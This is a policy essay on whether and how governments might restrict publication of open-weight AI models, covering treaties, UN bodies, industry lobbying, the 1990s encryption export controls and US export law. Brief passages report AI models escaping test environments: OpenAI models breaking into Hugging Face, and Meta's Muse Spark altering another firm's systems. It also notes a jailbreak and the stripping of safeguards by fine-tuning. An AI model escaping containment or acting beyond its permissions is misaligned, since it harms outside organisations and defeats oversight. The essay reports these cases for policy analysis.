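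Restricting releases in a few developer states would invite an objection that critics of the nuclear order have made for decades, because the American and Chinese governments would go on using the most capable models while deciding that nobody else may hold a copy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and India has always refused to sign on those terms. In 1998, the year India tested weapons again, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Critics also point out that the five recognised powers promised to pursue disarmament and still have their weapons.

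Defenders of a club can answer that the present system is no more democratic. When a company in California or Hangzhou publishes a model that someone could use to attack other countries' hospitals and banks, it makes that decision for those countries without consulting them. A release restriction also binds only the members' own companies. No government has a right to another country's trade secrets, and most foreign users could still use the models through hosted services.

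That answers the moral complaint fairly well, but the practical one is harder to answer. The club will eventually want other governments to take down leaked weights, extradite thieves and perhaps join. Governments that regard it as a cartel will be slower to help, so the objection is mostly about problems that arise some years after the club forms.

### Broad membership now or broad membership later

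Advocates of universal participation often conflate two claims about timing. The first is that a restriction will fail unless nearly all states join at the outset. The second is that it will eventually fail unless membership grows as more states become able to build the restricted models.

There is little evidence for the first claim. For it to be true, states without developers would have to be able to defeat the restriction today, by attracting a leading company or by hosting weights that nobody has released. The second claim is much stronger, and many supporters of a small group would accept it, but it doesn't follow that the group can put off negotiating with other states. UN members agreed in September 2024 to hold a dialogue on AI governance, and the first one took place more than 21 months later, even though it committed nobody to anything. A frontier data centre can be built in about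 four months, so if members begin negotiating only when an outsider starts building one, they will probably finish after the outsider has trained its model.

Several designs therefore start small and expand. Finke's agreement would begin with the NATO states and China, which would press others to sign. He thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably join. Belfield would begin with safety evaluations of leading models, build up the network of national AI safety institutes, and develop common safeguards through the international AI summits. His chip agreement would come later, to reinforce the safeguards. Both proposals cover more than release, but a release restriction could expand in the same way.

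The agreement would need a trigger for membership that comes well before a state can train a dangerous model, such as plans for a data centre above a certain size. It would also need to offer new members something in return. Hosted access to models is the obvious candidate, but the US order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide gave other governments reason to doubt that access will last. Leicht suggests that a country can partly protect its access by having a developer's data centres on its territory. If the developer breaks its contract and stops serving the country, the country can stop those data centres from serving anyone else. New members might therefore accept a release restriction in exchange for hosted models that run on machines within their borders. But each additional site would be another place from which the weights could be stolen.

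### Middle powers building their own

Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", to develop leading models jointly. In late 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The bridge powers are stronger in talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling computing power, researchers and specialised data, as European states did for aircraft at Airbus, so that members share the fixed cost of training and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

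The plan's supply of computing power is doubtful, because it relies on five European "gigafactories" having more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and Leicht expects none to operate before 2028. He would rather persuade American developers to put a sizeable minority of their computing and business in allied democracies, which would give the host countries some leverage without the expense of building a rival.

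Joint development could both hinder and help a release restriction. If it succeeded, the developer states would have to persuade one more party, which would have a strong interest in proving its independence. But one partnership with a single release policy is much easier to deal with than six national champions that each decide for themselves. Joint development might also make a restriction more acceptable to the partnership's members, since they would have a capable model of their own and less need for other developers' weights.

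### What a release restriction cannot reach

A rule on publication doesn't affect what a developer does with a model it keeps. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Keeping weights private can limit what malicious users get, but it does nothing about a model that causes harm on its own, which could happen during training or internal use. A company could comply fully and still use a dangerous model for its own research without telling anybody.

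The restriction would also leave a gap for state use, because the governments that would enforce it are themselves customers for the most capable models. Leicht recounts that after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, in a dispute that Redwood says was over terms of use, the US defence secretary announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from work for defence contractors. A government willing to respond to a refusal in this way is unlikely to enforce a release rule against its own army.

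These gaps mainly show that the rules need to cover more activities, though people sometimes cite them as reasons for universal participation. Dangerous training and internal use happen in the same few states that would restrict release, and those states could limit both without waiting for others. Limiting them would be harder than restricting release. Finke points out that even a cap on the computing power used in training would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

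### What the UN offers

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI and set out their mandates in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, no more than two from any one country. It produces an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss cooperation. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters.

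Neither body can make binding rules. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write that the Dialogue lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments, and that its first session largely left out war and domestic surveillance. Chatham House adds that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology, and that decisions by consensus risk being weakened to the little that every government will accept.

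Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But Aneja and Gupta note that the United States stayed away or at the margins, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that China has ambitions to build an alternative set of institutions. Broad participation therefore does not guarantee the commitment of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for open weights.

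Many of the countries that did attend want more access to AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that governments' statements diverged on human rights and offered little on how to keep AI from threatening peace and security. Universal access to AI was the shared theme that seemed most likely to produce commitments. The General Assembly's list of topics for the Dialogue includes "the development of" open AI models. This is a problem for a universal agreement to restrict release, because many of the governments it would include would rather have the weights.

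The process may still produce something useful. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these will inform a review in September 2027, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue. The panel could help with restricting releases by giving governments a common account of what the models can do. A restriction needs an agreed way to tell which models are dangerous, and states outside the club might trust a panel drawn from every region more than they trust American or Chinese regulators.

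### Sceptics of treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, think the United States should not accept any binding limits on its AI industry. They argue that countries cannot agree on what "safe" AI means, and that competitors will not grant the deep access to models and data needed to check compliance. Nuclear treaties had a clearer goal, and inspectors could look for scarce and bulky components. They also argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, so rivals would use an agreement to catch up.

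A ban on publishing models avoids part of this problem, because open violations are easy to spot. The disagreement over safety remains, since somebody still has to decide which models the ban covers. The worry about rivals catching up also applies differently to release, because an American developer that keeps its weights private isn't handing them to Chinese competitors and can keep improving the model.

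McBride and Thierer criticize global agreements, but little of their criticism depends on how many states sign. Their main concern is China, which would be party to any agreement able to contain open weights. If they are right about China's reliability, an agreement between two states would probably fail for much the same reasons as one among 190.

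## The case against restricting open releases

McBride and Thierer object to binding the AI industry by treaty. Other critics would oppose a release restriction whether one country or every country adopted it, because they think open models do more for safety, competition and independence than withholding them could. Only one of their main arguments, that a state which restricts releases alone loses the market to foreign developers, depends on how many states take part.

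### The July 2026 joint statement

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a three-page statement aimed at American policymakers. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026) reported growing speculation that the Trump administration might restrict open models. The first published copy lists 25 signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 that day, and by 3 August the list on Microsoft's website had passed 270.

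The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among chip and cloud companies as well as model developers, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also defend open weights on safety grounds, citing defenders' needs and outside scrutiny. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They want targeted action against unlawful copying through distillation, but no sweeping limits on the technique.

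The statement contains no figures and doesn't say when a restriction would stop being premature. It recommends protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule makes sense for products their makers can recall, but by the time a model's weights have demonstrably caused harm, copies will be too widespread to recall.

Much of the economic case is also about models that a narrow restriction would not cover. The signatories advise organisations to save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and to use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. A hospital that wants a model to summarise its records on its own machines would lose little if governments restricted only the few models that could help someone attack a power grid, but it would lose a lot if they set the threshold too low or never raised it as defences improved.

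### Who would profit

*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that the first 25 signatories included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds, and that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Most of these businesses benefit from free models, because anyone who downloads one still needs chips and servers to run it.

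Companies that sell hosted access have the opposite interest. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Critics made this charge mainly against Anthropic, which did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that the company was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 and that businesses were paying premium prices for its models.

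Sacks's account fits the other closed developers less well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's two biggest closed-model rivals, signed the statement within days of its publication. Signing required little of them, however, because the statement doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. American officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei acknowledged that this would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He is right about a ban on business use, but a release restriction would keep the weights from criminals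 as well as businesses. The American debate often confuses the two measures.

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too. The same rules could still be harder on open developers, because a developer whose hosted model fails a test can add filters and try again, while filters do little for a model whose users can remove them. Anthropic could therefore sincerely oppose a ban and still gain from the policy it prefers.

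### Defenders need models they can run themselves

The best evidence for this argument is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff had to feed a model large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running it locally also meant that the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

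This is a single case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the problem it describes is real. Developers could give vetted security teams hosted access with fewer safeguards. That would not help a team that cannot send its data to another company. Developer states could let developers lend weights to such teams under contract, though each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak.

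The case also shows that defenders can do useful work with a model that is already public, and no restriction on later releases would take GLM-5.2 away from them. The signatories answer that defenders need "comparable capabilities" to attackers', so an ageing open model will not be enough for long. Defenders can manage with weaker models if a restriction keeps the strongest ones from most criminals, but if criminals get those anyway through theft or foreign releases, the restriction mainly deprives defenders of them.

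Amodei disputes that broad access generally favours defence. Like Scher and colleagues, he worries that biology will favour attackers, since defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. In hacking, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and fix a flaw, so the argument that defenders need access is much stronger there than in biology.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restriction more broadly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, and prefer "resilience", which means building defences throughout society. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. This is a problem for both sides, since supporters of a temporary restriction also count on governments to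 use the extra time to build defences.

### Closed models concentrate power

If a few companies hold all the most capable models, a fault, a breach or a political decision at any one of them affects everybody who depends on it. In June 2026, for example, a US order took two Anthropic models offline. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a handful of dominant companies might capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors. A government permit for each release is the kind of rule they could use.

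The concern is greater outside the United States and China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing power, and that only 30 of those offer the specialised chips AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. Gomes argues that, for most countries, adapting somebody else's open model is one of the few ways to have an AI system they control.

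These figures support his claim about dependence. His other main claim, that restricting access moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, has weaker support. He expects users to turn to unauthorised tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western regulation. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence shows that determined buyers evade export controls and that office workers ignore company policy. It does not show what people do when a developer never publishes a model and they have nothing to download.

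Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses as open ones. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. This is solid evidence that hosting a model doesn't in itself make it safe. However, a company that discovers such an attack can close the account or withdraw the service, so the experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of release are equally risky.

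Gomes's alternative is to build controls into AI chips. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly today's frontier models, would run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying. This would preserve wide access, but people could no longer download these models and run them on any machine. The controls would also take years to work because existing chips lack them, and Gomes thinks they would probably need an international body similar to the nuclear inspection agency. His paper therefore gives little support to leaving the release of near-frontier models unrestricted.

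Another common objection is that a ban cannot be enforced. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban on published weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun bans, yet governments have enforced them and made the public safer. The comparison is poor because guns, unlike model weights, cannot be copied for free. But Peng's objection concerns weights that are already public, so a rule that applies before publication largely avoids it.

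### A state that restricts alone loses the market

The argument that American politicians hear most is that if the United States prevents its developers from publishing models, people who want open models will use Chinese ones. The danger would remain, and American companies would lose the customers. Brookings compares this to electric cars, saying that punitive American tariffs on Chinese vehicles raised prices at home and sped up Chinese dominance elsewhere. Brookings gives no figures for the comparison, and tariffs keep foreign goods out, whereas a release restriction is closer to a government forbidding its own carmakers to export.

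The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, argues that Chinese developers have already become the default source of open weights. It attributes their success largely to price. Any company with servers can offer an open model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. American developers release open models irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around them. The paper also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. Its explanation of why developers choose Chinese models rests mostly on economic reasoning rather than data.

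The leading American companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute proposes granting it on the condition that companies that use it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Although this plan is meant to promote open models, it requires an evaluation before release much like the one Belfield wants. The main difference is that the institute would require companies to release a model that passes, while Belfield would only permit it.

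Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks American methods for making open models safer would then spread with the models. He also argues that the United States needs strong open models of its own before it proposes joint rules to China, because otherwise the proposal will look like an attempt to cripple a competitor.

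The market-loss argument is persuasive against an American restriction that China does not match. It would be much weaker if both countries restricted the same models, because customers could not switch to an equivalent Chinese model. American developers might still lose some customers if third countries caught up, or if the prospect of restrictions led businesses to build on whichever country's models seemed more likely to stay available.

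### Outside scrutiny improves safety

Anyone can test an open model, including people the developer would rather exclude. The joint statement compares this to open-source software, where many readers find flaws that a closed team might miss, and warns that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Brookings makes the same argument. Neither provides evidence on how many flaws outsiders have found in open models compared with closed ones.

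The analogy with software is also incomplete. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can read the faulty lines, repair them and send out an update, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Users may also decline an update, especially if it removes an ability they want. Scrutiny after release is better for revealing problems than for fixing copies already downloaded. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Özcan and colleagues take a middle position, favouring openness wherever developers and governments can monitor and respond to misuse.

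Governments could keep much of the benefit of scrutiny without open release by requiring developers to give independent researchers access to the weights on secure machines. But a developer or a government would then choose the researchers, who would not need to be selected if the weights were public.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The best precedent for opponents of restriction is the American attempt to control exports of encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

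American law originally classed nearly all encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* says the government generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. Companies could also export some stronger 56-bit software to banks and American-controlled subsidiaries. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies complained that making separate domestic and foreign versions was impractical. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. It dropped that condition in 1998.

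A 1996 government study found that every country that was a major producer of commercial encryption, not only the United States, controlled exports to some extent. Encryption was also on the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 supplier countries. But until December 1998, the group's rules exempted mass-market encryption software, the kind that ordinary people and businesses were most likely to buy.

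Foreign companies sold encryption that US export rules kept American companies from selling abroad. In June 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997 (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, George Washington University, 1999). At least 167 of these products used strong encryption, mostly with keys of 112 bits or more. In all, 512 foreign companies made or distributed encryption products. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

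The survey quotes an advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that could offer banks stronger encryption than American browsers had. Brokat barely existed in 1994 but had half of the European internet banking market four years later. Other foreign companies advertised that buying American products meant red tape and possibly weak security.

The survey was partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, and at least one of its authors worked for an American security software company. Its counts are a good measure of what was available, but they do not show how much business American companies lost or that the controls caused the foreign growth. The 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, by Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, repeated the survey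 17 years later and found 546 foreign products, very few of which had been in the earlier survey.

Courts disagreed about whether the export controls on encryption violated the right to free speech. Officials let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a diskette with the same code, and a federal court in Washington, DC sided with them. The court declined to consider whether the code was already available abroad because it treated that as a question of foreign policy. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one in favor of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own code. It held that source code could count as speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the Constitution protects source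 code, but it accepted that national security might still justify controls.

By then the government had largely relented. Rules issued on 14 January 2000 let companies export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism. In October it further loosened controls on exports to 23 countries, including sales to their governments. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still required advance reviews, reports on exports, and licenses for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

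### How well the precedent fits

The analogy with encryption is weakest on cost. A small company could write a good encryption product from published mathematics, and by 1999 Estonia, Iceland and the Isle of Man had joined the list of producers. Building a near-frontier model still takes a lot of money and many advanced chips. Gomes reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, but that the computing power needed for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. The developer states therefore do not yet face competing suppliers in anything like 35 countries.

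The encryption precedent would fit quite well, though, if the United States restricted release without China. One foreign supplier of comparable products is enough to defeat such a policy, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek already publish their models. The precedent is therefore a much stronger argument against acting alone than against acting with every other developer state.

Strong encryption also differs from AI models in its effects as it spreads. It hampers police and spies, but it mainly protects its users. An expert committee concluded in 1996 that the advantages of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that its widespread use was inevitable in the long run. Someone could agree with both judgements and still want to withhold a model that helps its users attack other people.

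The export controls on encryption did cause some delay. According to the 1996 government study, they may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. But the Irish-British company Baltimore sold a product that added strong encryption to browsers limited to 40 bits. The people who went without strong encryption were therefore mostly those who used whatever came with their software, while anyone determined to have it, including a criminal, could buy it abroad. A restriction on model releases that worked the same way would delay ordinary users more than determined criminals.

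### Where the three positions part

Some of the disagreement between supporters of a small group, supporters of near-universal participation and opponents of any restriction is about values, such as how much inconvenience to millions of users is worth a lower chance of a catastrophe. Much of the rest turns on five questions of fact:

- **Can the developer states stop a publication in advance?** All versions of the proposal need governments with the legal power to withhold weights, and the will to use it against companies that object.
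- **Would China take part?** If it would not, the market-loss argument applies in full and a small group has little to offer. If it would, opponents of restriction lose one of their best arguments.
- **How many countries can train a near-frontier model, and how fast is the number growing?** A small group works best if the number stays low. Rapid growth would favour broad membership, or, if it went as far as it did with encryption, giving up on restriction.
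- **Can developers keep the weights they withhold?** Theft, leaks and distillation could spread a capability even if every developer state kept its word.
- **How much delay does a restriction buy, and for whom?** A few months might be enough to repair important software, but only if the restriction holds back attackers more than it holds back the people doing the repairs.

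## What the United States and the European Union can require before weights are published

An American developer does not need permission to publish a model's weights. The US government could probably still stop a release, at least temporarily, by sending the developer a letter like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. The developer would have a good argument that the letter was unlawful, because US export law largely exempts published information. The European Union has clearer rules that cover the most capable open models, but they apply to what developers supply to the European market and do not forbid publication elsewhere.

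### American export law and published information

The most relevant American law is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover technology and software as well as goods. Emailing a controlled design to a firm abroad is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign colleague in the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

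Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published information, so someone may need a licence to send a controlled design to one foreign company but not to post it publicly for the whole world. The exemption protects science and free speech, and it did little harm while companies and governments kept their most sensitive technology secret. Applied to model weights, it leaves the law with the least control over public release, which transfers them most widely.

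The government kept the exemption when it first put weights under export control. In an earlier review, NTIA advised against restricting open weights "at this time" and recommended continued monitoring, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule barred companies from exporting those weights to a bottom tier of countries, which included China. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the top tier (the United States and its close allies) could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

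Open-weight models were exempt however much computing power their developers had used. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, since there was little point in restricting them when people could already download a model at least as good. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

The threshold was also high. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (weights) a model uses for each token, or word fragment, times the number of tokens in its training data. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even without the exemption for open models, the rule would not have covered a model trained with that much compute, because the threshold was more than thirty times higher.

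The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". No other federal rule has specifically controlled the publication of weights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, but they don't need the state's approval to release it.

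### The voluntary testing programme

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models. They can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency runs classified tests. Agencies had until 1 August to design the programme, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

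The order gives no agency the power to stop a release. It expressly disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing or permit system for developing or publishing models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The programme also seems to exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy wrote in August that this was one of the few details that had become public, and he attributed it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing contractor's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and could apparently do so without the review a hosted model would get.

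This is backwards if the purpose is to prevent misuse, since the developer can't withdraw an open model if a problem turns up later. MacCarthy considers the programme "voluntary in name only" for hosted models, since companies know that the government may impose export controls on them if they refuse. Developers of open models have less reason to worry while the government isn't asking them to take part.

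### The order to Anthropic, step by step

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release.

Then somebody found a way around the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the model could help produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

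On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Miami Herald reports that Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned off both models covered by the letter for everyone.

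The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a licence, citing Anthropic's safeguards and its commitment to work with the government on future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

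The government can therefore shut down an American company's hosted model and then choose who gets it back first, without having set any standard in advance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the shutdown because it was based on a single report of a jailbreak, with no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. The decision came ten days after the executive order disclaiming mandatory licensing.

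The shutdown did not restrain foreign developers of open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware, according to an article in Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter, so the shutdown had more effect on how the company marketed the model than on whether it was built.

### Could a letter stop a publication?

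If Commerce sent a similar letter to an American company about to publish a dangerous model's weights, the government would in one way have a better case than it had against Anthropic. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Anthropic's users had only hosted access, and it is unclear whether that counts as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to think that access to Fable is not an export. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Commerce might argue that users could copy a hosted model's abilities through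 distillation, but that is much like this reverse engineering, which the rule already disregards. Commerce also justified restricting foreigners from all countries by citing a regulation about military intelligence in only certain countries, such as Russia and China. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

None of these objections would help a company that was about to post the weights themselves. Its best defence would be the exemption for published information. Commerce could reply that the exemption covers only material that is already public, and that these weights are not yet public. The company could point to older Commerce guidance, which told scientists they needed no licence to send a paper containing controlled technology to a foreign journal, because the exemption included technology that the transaction itself would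 make public. By that reasoning, uploading weights for everyone to download would also be exempt.

Commerce wrote the exemption, however, and can narrow it, as it has done for guns. Since 2020 it has required a licence to post files online that a 3D printer can turn directly into a working firearm, though most other published technology remains exempt. A similar clause for the weights of certain models would restrict their release. It would be harder to draft than the gun clause, because officials would have to define which models were dangerous enough to cover, and a threshold based on training compute would miss capable models trained with less.

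The courts might well accept such a clause. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, and Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports. The main remaining challenge would be constitutional.

Few companies would defy a government letter by publishing the weights, because a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A letter would therefore probably delay publication long enough for the government to examine the model or write a better rule. It would be much less reliable for keeping weights private for years, especially if the company went to court and a comparable foreign model was already available.

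Rozenshtein and Transformer would prefer Congress to create a proper licensing law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would too, in principle. Days before the letter arrived, he had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The act would help the government with cases like Anthropic's, but it is not aimed at the publication of weights.

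### Free speech

A US rule against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The encryption cases of the 1990s did not settle the question, and weights are further from ordinary speech than the source code in those cases was. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody can read billions of weights and learn what the developer meant to express. An essay in Lawfare argues that there is no general right to distribute weights.

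Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because of what they are made from and because they model expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and limits no more speech than necessary. A rule covering only models shown to help with biological weapons might survive, but one covering every model above a compute threshold would be easier to challenge because it would also restrict models that pose little danger.

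A permit system creates a further difficulty because it stops publication before any court has found it harmful, and American courts are especially suspicious of such "prior restraints". In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal, and leave the final decision to a judge, who must also act promptly. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

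A government that wants its rule to last would need published criteria, a deadline for each decision and quick court review. The June letter had none of these. These safeguards would slow the system somewhat, but a developer would lose little by waiting a few weeks to publish a model, and without them a court could strike down an unlawful ban when the government most needed it.

### Controls that remain after publication

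After weights are published, governments can still restrict things people need to use them. Khawam argues that export controls can work at this stage, but only at chokepoints, the few places where a government has authority over something users cannot easily get elsewhere.

Computing power is the most promising of these. A user who has the weights of a very large model still needs many advanced chips to run it for a lot of customers, and more to train it further. The November 2026 Commerce rule on remote access, which CSIS's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* discusses, may make it harder for a Chinese company to keep renting American chips in, say, Malaysia to build on an open model. But the rule is meant for companies that need a lot of computing power. A criminal group that wants to run one copy of a model needs far less, and can rent it in small amounts or use its own machines.

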